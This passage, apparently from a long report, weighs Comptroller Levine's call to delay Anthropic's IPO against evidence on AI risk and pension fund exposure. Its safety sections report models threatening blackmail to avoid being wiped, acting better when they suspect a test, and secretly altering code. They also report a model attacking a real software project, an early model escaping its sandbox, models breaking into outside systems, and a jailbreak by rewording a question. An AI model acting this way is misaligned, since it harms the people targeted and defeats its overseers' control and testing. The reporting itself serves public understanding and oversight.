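One objection to Levine's request is that pausing an IPO does not pause AI development. The reply is that the IPO would help fund that development. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the company needed more capital than private markets could keep supplying at the frontier, according to *Anthropic Eyes IPO for Frontier AI Funding*, a summary of her remarks on the trade website AI Productivity. If she was right, a long delay would have forced Anthropic to build more slowly; if not, the company had less need of the IPO and could have waited without much harm. Either way, the objection does not show that the request was pointless.

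The request could have had an unwelcome side effect, because a delay would have slowed only Anthropic. SpaceX had already raised its money on the stock market, and Google pays for its AI research out of a much larger business. Anthropic had argued that a pause by one developer only changes which company leads. Levine's supporters could answer that OpenAI was also waiting, since 东方财富网 reported that it was not expected to list until 2027. Two of the leading developers would then have been outside the stock market at the same time, though neither would have been bound to build more slowly.

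Private money was also plentiful. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. That was about four-fifths of what the IPO later brought in. Another such round could have replaced most of the IPO's proceeds, in which case the delay would not have slowed anything. Anthropic was also planning a $15 billion credit line, though as part of the IPO, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Said to Postpone IPO to Just Before Midterms*.

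Daniela Amodei's remark is the obvious answer, but the figures reported with it do not prove the point. AI Productivity put the cost of training one frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so $65 billion would pay for dozens of them. Most of the need must lie elsewhere, presumably in data centers and in the computing power that runs Claude for customers. Levine's better answer is that private investors choose to invest, can negotiate terms and can ask for information that the public does not get. If they finance the company for another year, the risk stays with people who agreed to take it. This argument is weaker for the pension funds, whose private stake came through outside managers.

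Retirees could also lose from a delay. Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the country's largest public pension plans stood to gain from Anthropic's listing. She was not criticizing Levine, but anyone who argues from retirees' possible losses has to count their possible gains too. Early investors have few ways to sell their holdings until a company lists, and market conditions can worsen while they wait. Conditions were already worsening in October. Interest rates had risen, the midterm elections were close, and September had been the slowest month for IPOs since March, with five larger companies raising $1.9 billion, 方 reported.

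Those conditions also show that postponing an IPO is an ordinary business decision. The ring maker Oura and the insurance company Bamboo had just shelved theirs because of the market. Anthropic had been expected to publish its prospectus in early September and then moved the IPO to late October, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters. Companies often delay IPOs, but almost never for the reason Levine gave. A delay of a few months would have made other pension plans wait and exposed them to the market for longer, but they would have kept their shares.

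The most serious objection is that Levine wanted Anthropic to be transparent, yet an indefinite pause could have kept the prospectus out of public view. Some of its contents had reached the press by October 16, when 东方财富网 reported that about 80 of its 261 pages covered risks and only 48 described the business. The risks included models that resist being shut down, hide information or behave in ways that resemble blackmail. The version Anthropic later filed publicly had 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A pause would also have delayed Anthropic's first quarterly reports and the easier route to suing its directors.

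Investors can read all 93 pages, with their long list of dangers, and still not know whether to assume a chance of 1% or 20%. "This is not an ordinary technology risk," one expert told CBS News. Levine's main concern was that describing a danger does not reduce it.

Anthropic could have disclosed its risks and still delayed the sale. A company can publish its prospectus, give investors and outside experts several months to study it, and only then hold the roadshow and price the shares. The public would have had the formal account of the risks while METR did its work, and Anthropic could still have decided not to sell. Levine's request, as reported, did not separate publishing the prospectus from selling the shares. Asking for a longer gap between the two would have answered the objection about disclosure, and anyone could have checked the dates to see whether Anthropic had complied.

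## The evidence on the risks the letter named

Levine's share-price argument depends on how likely a serious incident was, and in mid-October 2026 nobody had a reliable estimate of that. The available evidence, much of it published by Anthropic, ranged from staged experiments to real break-ins. It supported some of Levine's concerns much better than others.

### Safety: the report Levine probably cited

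The Anthropic report on autonomous models that Levine cited was probably a 2026 report from the company's fellowship program, published on its Alignment Science Blog. This identification is based only on the report's contents. The researchers describe AI agents that secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabeled transcripts to influence later decisions. They also describe agents that coached people to disclose confidential information, which is not among the reported examples.

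All of these cases happened in simulations. They follow up Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. In its best-known experiment, researchers gave Claude a routine goal and access to a fictional company's email. Claude could learn from the messages that an executive planned to wipe it at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It wrote to him, threatening to tell his wife and his superiors unless he canceled the wipe.

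The researchers ran scenarios of this kind on 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Models that normally refuse harmful requests sometimes turned to blackmail or corporate espionage when they had no other way to reach their goals. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs. That figure is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately left Claude few other options.

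In the same study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If models behave better when they suspect a test, tests can make them look safer than they are.

Anthropic called the newer cases "early warning signs" and stressed that they were not real-world incidents. They show that current models can behave this way, but not how often they would or how much damage they would do. They also help sort Levine's examples into misuse and loss of control. In the fraud case, the agent was helping a dishonest user. In the altered-code case, the agent hid what it was doing, which is closer to a loss of control.

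The press had reported the prospectus's warnings about such behavior by September 30, two weeks before the letter (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Reportedly Warns Models Might Exhibit Behaviours Resembling Blackmail*, 2026). The warnings resemble what the experiments had found, so the prospectus added legal weight but probably little new evidence.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

The simulations do not produce an overall estimate of the danger, but Anthropic gives one in separate documents. In February 2026, it rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, would sabotage the organizations using it as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic believed the model had no consistent, dangerous goals of its own and was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Its rating also relied on monitoring, security controls and audits of the model's behavior.

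METR reviewed this assessment and agreed with the rating, but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That track record is reasonable evidence about a model already on the market, but it doesn't exist yet when a company is deciding whether to release a new one.

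Anthropic also published a broader Risk Report that month, which considered at least eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, including by sabotaging research at other AI companies and decisions inside major governments. A second Risk Report, published on August 14, ran to 186 pages and covered February through July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

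This was the latest official rating when Levine wrote, and it had worsened within six months. But the ratings are verbal, and an investor would need probabilities to price the shares. Anthropic was also rating its own products shortly before an IPO. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz was still moderately reassured in his *Anthropic Risk Report*, because the company had disclosed alarming things it could have withheld. His judgment assumed that Anthropic had not left out the most alarming ones.

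### Safety: incidents outside the simulations

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted.

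The institute then replayed the scenario to learn why. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. It therefore seems to have had the relevant knowledge without acting on it. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so, as in the blackmail study, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

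Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. That assessment and the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* came out in October 2026, so Levine may not have seen either when he wrote his letter.

The test is better evidence on Levine's concern about loss of control than any simulation, because Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its task against a real target. The safeguards were off, so the test does not show what an ordinary customer could have made Claude do. But those safeguards exist mainly to stop people from using the model for hacking, and they do not replace the model's own ability to recognize the limits of its task.

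Another incident became public before the letter. In September, an AI agent that Anthropic had developed went out of control and sent US police a false tip about an unsolved murder, 东方财富网 reported. A false tip can waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion, but it is far less serious than the catastrophic incident Levine described. By October 14, there was good evidence that Anthropic's models sometimes acted in ways that nobody wanted. Predicting a catastrophe from that evidence still required assumptions about how much more capable the models would become and how well the company's controls would keep up.

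### Cyberattacks: Mythos Preview

The evidence about hacking relied less on predictions. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. The company instead gave it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The Next Web reported about 50 partners, while *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, reported around 40.

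Officials in Washington reacted immediately. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of large banks. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back while officials worked out what to do. The Bank of Canada met with the country's major banks about the same risk. These meetings show that officials took the announcement seriously, but they are weak evidence of what the model could do, since outsiders had had little time to study it.

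Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence two months later in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding a flaw in software from exploiting it. Finding a flaw means noticing, for example, that a program does not check the length of the data it receives. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must write an input that uses the mistake to take control of the program, often by combining several flaws and getting around other defenses. Many flaws are never exploited because exploiting them is difficult.

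Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview, in April, showed a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic said that Mythos could discover thousands of unpatched security holes across every major operating system and browser. This was the best-known claim about the model, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many holes an older model would have found with the same time and money. The review therefore undercut that claim, while confirming that Mythos could produce working exploits. The second ability matters more for attacks, because an attacker needs a working exploit and defenders can repair a flaw as soon as someone finds it.

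Anthropic also had trouble containing the model. During one test, an early version escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to cut it off from other systems. It reached the internet without permission and emailed the supervising researcher to report its success, The Next Web reported. On the day of the announcement, an unauthorized group got access to Mythos through a contractor at one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Tech Trenches. Restricting a dangerous model to a few dozen organizations works only if all of them, and their suppliers, can keep others out.

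### Cyberattacks: break-ins at real companies

By August, Anthropic had also disclosed actual intrusions. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to Amodei on August 10 about three incidents in which Anthropic models had hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge. They complained that Anthropic had not released the logs, the records of what the models had done. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, apparently describing the same events, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during controlled evaluations. Both descriptions can be true, because a test meant to stay inside a simulated network can reach a real one if someone sets it up badly or the model finds a way out.

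Anthropic replied on August 24, but Representative Greg Casar sent a follow-up letter. He still wanted to know when the company's rules require staff to report an incident to senior executives, the affected companies and the government. He wrote that Anthropic had not answered whether it would commit to guardrails that guaranteed no recurrence, or whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before such guardrails existed. No software company could honestly give that guarantee. His questions about reporting were easier to answer, and an investor would have wanted the answers too.

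Together with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, these incidents show that by the summer of 2026 frontier models could get into real companies' systems without being asked to. They do not show that AI had caused a large loss. The known intrusions arose from testing, and Amodei's botnet scenario remained a forecast, though outsiders had already seen and partly measured the ability it concerned.

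### Misuse before the Fable 5 dispute

People had already used Claude in fraud schemes and attempts to write malware, and someone had recently used it to steal data from the Mexican government, according to cybersecurity researchers cited in an article on the AI Now Institute's website. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argued that Anthropic had always focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on the harm existing systems could do.

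There were also signs that models might assist with much worse crimes. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that the models had knowingly given small amounts of help toward developing chemical weapons. That help falls far short of what someone would need to make a usable weapon, because most of the difficulty lies in getting the materials and doing the laboratory work.

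In August, Anthropic admitted that its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. It retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, ai.rud.is wrote. The episode also weakens any argument that the risk is low because there have been no incidents, since the company had not known that one of its main safeguards was incomplete.

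### The dispute over Fable 5

Levine's argument came closest to being tested in June. Less than two weeks after Anthropic filed for its IPO, its newest products were taken off the market because of a disputed safety flaw.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It belonged to the same class as Mythos but was for general use, with guardrails that blocked high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Some requests went to a weaker model. Fortune (2026) reported on June 11 that Anthropic did not make this clear at first and that users objected to the lack of transparency.

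Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found they could get information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable by rephrasing a question. Getting around a model's guardrails this way is called a jailbreak. According to media reports that Roytburg summarized, the researchers took their finding to the White House, though some suggested they had gone to Anthropic first. The Commerce Department responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. On Friday, June 12, Anthropic announced that it was taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

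David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the models or withdraw them and that the company had declined. Anthropic disputed this, Moneywise reported. If Sacks was right, the government imposed the export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused to cooperate. Anthropic's own public statements also gave some support to the government's concern. In April the company had kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and it was now relying on guardrails to make a similar model safe to sell. If rewording a question was enough to get past those guardrails, the reasons for restricting Mythos Preview applied to the new model too.

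Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that users could get the same information from rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives supported the company in a letter organized by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security. They called the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that companies were using the same models to find flaws in their own code, so removing the models hurt defenders as well as attackers. He thought the usual remedy was to report a jailbreak to the developer and let it fix the problem. He also objected that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials had reached their decision.

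The executives had the better case on whether this jailbreak was unusual. If a flaw gives attackers nothing they can't get from a competing product, it is a poor reason to withdraw only one product. But as Semafor pointed out, arguing that Fable was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws risked giving up Anthropic's moral high ground. In April Anthropic had presented its models as unusually dangerous, and in June its supporters had to argue that one of them was ordinary. Both positions could be true if the guardrails held back most of Fable's ability and the jailbreak released only a little of it. Outsiders could not check that while the government kept its reasons secret.

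The government was not neutral either. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk". In June, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, welcomed the new trouble as proof that the department had been right to break with Anthropic. The controls may have reflected that quarrel as much as the danger of a jailbreak. Amazon's motives were open to question too, since it sells rival models alongside Claude, though it would also lose money if its stake in Anthropic fell in value.

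### What the dispute meant for the IPO

The dispute complicated the IPO because it is hard to sell shares in a company whose newest product is unavailable. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue for lifting the controls. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that such disputes hurt Anthropic's future valuation and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. He expected the company and the government to reconcile within 48 hours and then clash again six weeks later.

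The controls later ended, and by December 2026 a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, was Anthropic's strongest public model. The financial damage did not last either, since the valuation Anthropic sought in October was about double its May valuation.

The episode partly supports Levine's argument. It confirms that a safety problem can take Anthropic's flagship product off the market overnight, but it also shows that the problem does not have to be serious. Roytburg reported no attack that used the jailbreak, so the commercial harm came from the government's reaction and not from the flaw. An investor therefore has to consider the chance that officials will overreact as well as the chance of a catastrophe, and an overreaction is probably much more likely.

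However, the valuation recovered quickly, which suggests that investors saw the shutdown as temporary. Delaying the IPO would also have done little to reduce this kind of risk. No model has ever been immune to jailbreaks, as Reed Albergotti wrote in Semafor, so Anthropic could not have removed the cause in a few more months. Clear rules about when the government may take a model off the market would have helped investors more, and only the government could have written them.

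### Pace: AI that speeds up AI research

Levine also worried that AI was advancing faster than the safeguards. Anthropic had already discussed this in early June, when it published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who reported that AI was accelerating the development of AI. By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company shipped, according to Tech Trenches.

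In the August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production software. Benzinga (2026) reported that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not believe AI had doubled its speed.

Those statements may seem inconsistent, but writing code is only part of research. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time on code and AI makes that part five times as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours then takes 60 hours for everything else and 8 hours for the code:

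100 ÷ (60 + 8) ≈ 1.47

The research is about one and a half times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would be only 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.67, times as fast. The 40% share of research time given to coding is invented, but the pattern holds for any similar split. To double the speed of research, AI would also have to help with the rest of the work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. The share of code that Claude writes is therefore a poor measure of how close Anthropic was to AI that improves itself with little human help.

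Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low" in August, but said it was less confident than before. Its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning the models scored too high for the tests to show further improvement. This matters for Levine's argument because the company was losing its ability to measure the trend at about the time the trend became worrying. A month later, Amodei wrote that progress had become much faster since about the summer. The rating and the essay do not necessarily conflict, since the report covered the months up to July and the essay was mostly about what might happen over the following year. Still, an investor who had read only the August rating would have been surprised by the essay's tone.

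Nearly all of this evidence came from Anthropic, which had reasons to make its progress look fast to investors and safe to regulators. METR published an independent assessment of the acceleration in November, the month after the letter. Anthropic also said that month that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

### The February change of policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, as competition between AI developers grew, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In the article on the AI Now Institute's site, Khlaaf said that Anthropic was giving up the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

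A more charitable reading follows Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. Leaving in place a promise the company no longer expected to keep would also have misled the public, and the Risk Reports gave outsiders more to examine than most companies offer. Still, disclosure is a weaker constraint than a commitment to stop. After February, a worse rating could embarrass Anthropic, but the company was no longer committed to pausing on its own if its safeguards fell behind.

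The change makes Levine's request easier to understand. An investor who trusted the old policy could expect Anthropic to hold back when its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its shareholders wanted. Without that commitment, the decision depended on the judgment of the directors, who would soon answer to public shareholders as well. The change also made Anthropic less likely to agree, since Levine was asking a single company to pause and Anthropic had by then decided against binding itself to such pauses.

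By October 14, the evidence was strongest for cyberattacks. An outside review had confirmed a jump in the models' ability to exploit flaws, and models from two companies had broken into real systems. The evidence was next strongest for misuse, with documented crimes but little sign that Claude had made a catastrophic one possible. For loss of control, there was good evidence of small failures but little of large ones. The concern about pace relied most on forecasts. Anthropic had reported that its research was speeding up, but the danger lay in what much faster research might lead to later. Press accounts of Levine's letter gave the least attention to cyberattacks, the risk for which he had the most evidence.

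## The pension funds' $7 million exposure to Anthropic

Levine based his financial argument on losses the pension funds might suffer, but in October 2026 they owned very little of Anthropic. One report put their holding at about $7 million. CNBC, after interviewing Levine, reported less than $10 million, all of it in private markets. Neither report named the private-equity funds involved or gave the date of the valuation.

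### The size of the stake

| $7 million compared with | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pension funds' assets | $330 billion | 0.002% |
| Their private-equity investments | $28.3 billion | 0.025% |
| The people they cover | 750,000 | About $9 each |
| Anthropic, at the valuation expected in October | $2 trillion | 0.00035% of the company |

The pension funds have to earn about $23 billion a year to meet their 7% target, or $7 million roughly every three hours. If their Anthropic stake had become worthless the day after the letter, the loss would have had no noticeable effect on retirees or the city budget.

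The last row of the table assumes that the $7 million figure was based on a $2 trillion valuation, which is unlikely because private-equity managers usually value their holdings once a quarter and investors receive the results months later. The New York City Comptroller's *NYC Employees Retirement System Investment Meeting Agenda Package* (2026), prepared for a June board meeting, gave private-equity returns only through December 31, 2025. Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, so the older the valuation behind the $7 million, the larger the share of the company it represented.

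| Valuation behind the $7 million | Share of Anthropic | Value of that share at $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $183 billion (September 2025) | 0.0038% | $77 million |
| $380 billion (February 2026) | 0.0018% | $37 million |
| $965 billion (May 2026) | 0.0007% | $15 million |
| $2 trillion (expected in October 2026) | 0.00035% | $7 million |

These figures don't account for the new shares Anthropic issued over this period, which would make the older stakes somewhat smaller. A figure given in October most likely used June 30 valuations, which would match the third row. Even in the first row, the stake would be only 0.02% of the pension funds' assets.

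### Owning a private company through an outside manager

A pension fund usually invests in unlisted companies through a private-equity fund, whose manager chooses the companies. The pension fund's board commits a sum to the private-equity fund, which is usually a limited partnership, and the manager calls for the money over several years as it finds investments. The partnership buys the shares and appears on the company's list of shareholders, while the pension fund owns part of the partnership.

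A pension fund can end up with a small stake in a company its comptroller wants to criticize, because private-equity managers choose the investments without the pension board. In an invented example, a board commits $100 million to a $2 billion private-equity fund for a 5% share. The manager later puts $40 million into Anthropic, so the pension fund's part is $2 million. If Anthropic's shares then rise to 3.5 times their purchase price, that part is worth $7 million.

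The pension fund cannot vote the shares because the partnership owns them and the manager acts for the partnership. Partnership agreements normally leave such decisions to the manager, and an investor who starts to run the partnership can become liable for its debts. Levine could ask a manager to raise his concerns with Anthropic, but the manager could refuse.

Selling is also difficult. The pension fund has no Anthropic shares to sell, only its interest in the partnership, which covers every company the manager has bought. A buyer usually needs the manager's consent and often demands a discount. The city has sold such interests before, on a large scale. The New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Lander and Pension Trustees Close Record Private Equity Secondary Sale* describes an auction under Levine's predecessor, Brad Lander, that attracted more than 80 potential bidders and included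 interests in over 125 private-equity funds. An auction like that can reshape a whole portfolio but is poorly suited to selling one $7 million position.

A listing eventually solves this problem, because the manager can sell the shares on the exchange and pay out the cash, or give the shares to its investors. But nearly all of Anthropic's existing shareholders had agreed to limits on selling for up to 180 days after the IPO, and some larger ones for up to a year, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a consumer guide based on the final prospectus. The limits end in stages. Up to 303 million shares become available on December 15, 2026, and up to another 303 million on January 5.

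### How the stake could grow without a decision by Levine

The pension funds' index portfolios could soon hold far more of Anthropic than their private-equity managers did. Levine's office had pointed out in October that these portfolios would have to buy Anthropic's shares once the company joined indexes such as the Russell 3000, which covers about 3,000 of the largest US companies.

Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) reported that the index providers FTSE Russell and Nasdaq changed their rules in 2026 to add very large newly listed companies to their indexes faster. Vanguard's guide for financial advisers, *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026), sets out the main providers' rules.

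| Index | Rule for a very large new company | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar's broad US indexes | After the fifth trading day | Expected in late November 2026 |
| Russell 1000, which is part of the Russell 3000 | After the fifth trading day | Expected December 14, 2026 |
| Nasdaq-100 | After the fifteenth trading day, if it would rank in the top 40 | December 21, 2026 |
| S&P 500 | After at least 12 months of trading, with a profit in the latest quarter and over the last four quarters combined | November 2027 at the earliest |

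Anthropic's fifth trading day fell just before Thanksgiving, so FTSE Russell planned to add it in the regular December review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Could Qualify for Russell 1000 After Nov. 19 Debut* (2026) reported that Anthropic needed freely traded shares worth at least $17.942 billion to qualify. The shares sold in the IPO were worth more than four times that. On December 3, Nasdaq confirmed when Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

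The amount a tracking portfolio must buy follows from a simple formula:

purchase = value of the index portfolio × the company's weight in the index

The weight is the value of the company's freely traded shares divided by the value of all the freely traded shares in the index. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, so its freely traded shares were worth about $81.3 billion. Vanguard expected a weight of up to 0.15% in the whole US market if that figure reached $105 billion, which implies a market of about $70 trillion:

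$81.3 billion ÷ $70 trillion ≈ 0.116%

The pension funds held $89.5 billion of US shares on June 30, 2026, according to the New York City Comptroller. If all of it tracked the broad market, they would have to buy:

$89.5 billion × 0.116% ≈ $104 million

That estimate is about fifteen times the private stake, but it is too high because active managers pick some of the shares. Traders Union's *BlackRock gets chance to retain New York City pension mandate in rebid*, relaying a Reuters report, put the pension funds' public shares at about $127 billion worldwide, with roughly $80 billion of that in index products. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Seeks Bids for Funds Run by BlackRock, State Street (2)* (2026) gave roughly $92 billion for the index portfolios. At $80 billion, index products make up 63% of the total. If the same proportion applies to US shares, about $56 billion tracks an index and the estimated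 purchase falls to about $65 million. The low end of Vanguard's range implies a larger market, which would reduce the purchase to about $46 million, still several times the $7 million private stake.

They could also rise, because index portfolios buy at the market price when the company joins the index, not at the IPO price. Anthropic's shares closed at $121.04 on December 3, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). At that price, and with the rest of the market unchanged, the $104 million would be about $150 million.

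The end of the selling limits would have a larger effect, because index providers raise a company's weight as more of its shares become freely tradable. Anthropic had 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the IPO and a private share sale alongside it. If half of them eventually counted as freely traded, the same method gives a holding of roughly $440 million to $700 million at the IPO price. That would be at most about 0.2% of the pension funds' assets, large enough for a trustee to ask questions about, but losing all of it would still not threaten anyone's pension.

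Levine makes none of these purchases. They are not quite automatic, though, because the boards choose which indexes to track. The New York City Comptroller announced that the search for index managers that began in June was open to several kinds of index, including ones that weigh environmental, social and governance factors. The boards could choose an index without Anthropic, but they would be deliberately departing from the market, and by Levine's account the funds had only ever excluded whole sectors.

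### What other pension funds stood to gain

Other public pension funds had much more money at stake in the listing. North Carolina committed roughly $250 million to Anthropic and about $40 million to OpenAI, according to *North Carolina Treasurer passes on SpaceX citing valuation concerns; favors OpenAI, Anthropic*, a summary on the investment site AllMind. By June, the state treasurer, Brad Briner, valued the Anthropic stake at more than $600 million, about 86 times New York City's. Briner thought investors had mispriced Anthropic earlier in the year, according to Traders Union's *North Carolina pension fund favors AI investments over SpaceX IPO*. The increase in the stake's value is close to what would result if the state invested at the February valuation and Briner used the one from May.

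The stake was probably worth more after the IPO. The IPO price valued Anthropic, excluding newly issued shares, about 45% above the May round. That increase would put North Carolina's holding at around $870 million and New York City's $7 million at about $10 million. WWAY's *North Carolina's Anthropic investment could benefit state workers, retirees* (2026), a local television report, described the state's gain as "major money".

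Nearly 20 public pension plans had some exposure to Anthropic, the trade publication CIO (2026) reported, citing a count by the Equable Institute, a nonprofit that studies public pensions. The Information listed Los Angeles, Orange County, Massachusetts and South Carolina among the subjects of Hornstein's October article on the coming windfall, along with Spark Capital, a venture capital firm that invested in Anthropic early. Spark's inclusion suggests that some of these plans held their stakes through outside managers, as New York City did. B.T.'s *Anthropics børsdebut udløser milliardgevinst til pensionskasse* (2026) reported after the first day of trading that the Danish pension fund PKA had gained at least a billion kroner, or roughly $150 million, on an early investment.

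The strongest financial argument against a delay is that these gains existed only on paper until the funds or their managers could sell. A 20% fall in Anthropic's valuation during a pause would have cost North Carolina about $120 million, based on the June value of its stake, and New York City $1.4 million. Other investors, including other states' public employees, therefore bore almost all the financial risk of the delay Levine requested.

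New York City and North Carolina also had opposite interests in Anthropic's share price. North Carolina already owned shares and wanted a high price. New York City had a private stake of only $7 million but would soon have to buy perhaps $100 million of shares for its index portfolios, so it would benefit from a low price. A price 10% lower when it bought would save it about $10 million on those shares and cost it $0.7 million on the private stake. The other funds' gains were therefore no reason for New York City's trustees to want an early listing. Levine did not make this argument, however, and a delay might have raised the price instead of lowering it.

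### How much influence a small holder has

In October, the $7 million gave Levine no vote, no right to Anthropic's internal information and no practical way to threaten to sell. He could ask for a meeting, write publicly and encourage larger investors to join him. He could also ask for things Anthropic could easily do, such as providing an earlier METR report. An indefinite postponement of a sale worth tens of billions of dollars was far more than a holder of this size could normally expect.

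The index holdings will bring votes but not control. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share, and all the ordinary shares divide the other 49.9%. That vote fills three of the seven board seats, so the founders can fill all three even if every public shareholder sides with Levine. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors.

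A lawsuit over the public mission is more realistic, since all the index estimates are well above the $2 million threshold that applies after a listing. To sue, the pension funds would have to hold the shares in their own accounts, not through a pooled fund, and they would still have to prove their case.

Anthropic had some reason to listen before any of this applied. Institutions bought more than 80% of the shares in the IPO, and underwriters want buyers who will hold for years, as public pension funds usually do. The pension funds' active managers, who run perhaps $47 billion of public shares, could choose not to buy. A public warning from their client could make them more cautious.

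The index portfolios will probably own more of Anthropic, but they give Levine much less bargaining power because their rules require them to buy the shares, so Anthropic has little need to win them over. Analysts at the bank Berenberg estimated that index funds could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic shares in the first month, and the pension funds would account for only about half a percent of that. Levine would have more influence by acting with other large investors, though the joint letter in May did not change SpaceX's voting rules.

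## How Anthropic and other investors responded

Anthropic contacted Levine within two days of his letter, whereas SpaceX had never answered the one he sent with DiNapoli and Frost in May. On the morning of October 16, DeItaone, an X account that posts market headlines, wrote that Anthropic had opened communication with the comptroller. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) republished the post and added that nobody had yet reported an outcome.

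### The contact with Levine

That afternoon the Colombian newspaper La República ran a Bloomberg story, *Anthropic inicia conversaciones con el Contralor de Nueva York* (2026), whose headline described the contact as the start of talks. "Talks" suggests that both sides want something from each other, while a line of communication can be a single phone call. Levine confirmed the contact, according to *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官* (2026), a summary that the Chinese site JRJ (金融界) produced with AI from other reports. Neither 24/7 Wall St. nor JRJ names the people who spoke, describes what they discussed, or quotes Anthropic on the contact.

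Anthropic had a legal reason to keep its side of the conversation private. SEC rules restrict what a company preparing an IPO may say in public, because its statements could promote the shares outside the prospectus. Since 2019, the rules have let any such company talk privately with large institutional investors to test their interest. 东方财富网 reported that Anthropic was meeting investors in the week of the letter and told them its third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than its second-quarter revenue. A company preparing an IPO would want to meet a pension system with $330 billion, so the call to Levine's office may have been ordinary investor relations as much as a response on AI safety.

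No result of the talks seems to have been made public. On November 2, Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) reported that Levine had repeated his warning, and mentioned no agreement or concession. He probably would not have repeated it if the talks had satisfied him. Anthropic listed in mid-November, as investors had expected before his letter.

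### METR's access to Anthropic

On October 15, the day after the letter, Anthropic announced that METR had employee-level access to assess the risks of its models. According to JRJ, the company said more powerful models need stronger protections and more sophisticated risk assessments. JRJ described the announcement as a first step in carrying out existing commitments and did not present it as a reply to Levine.

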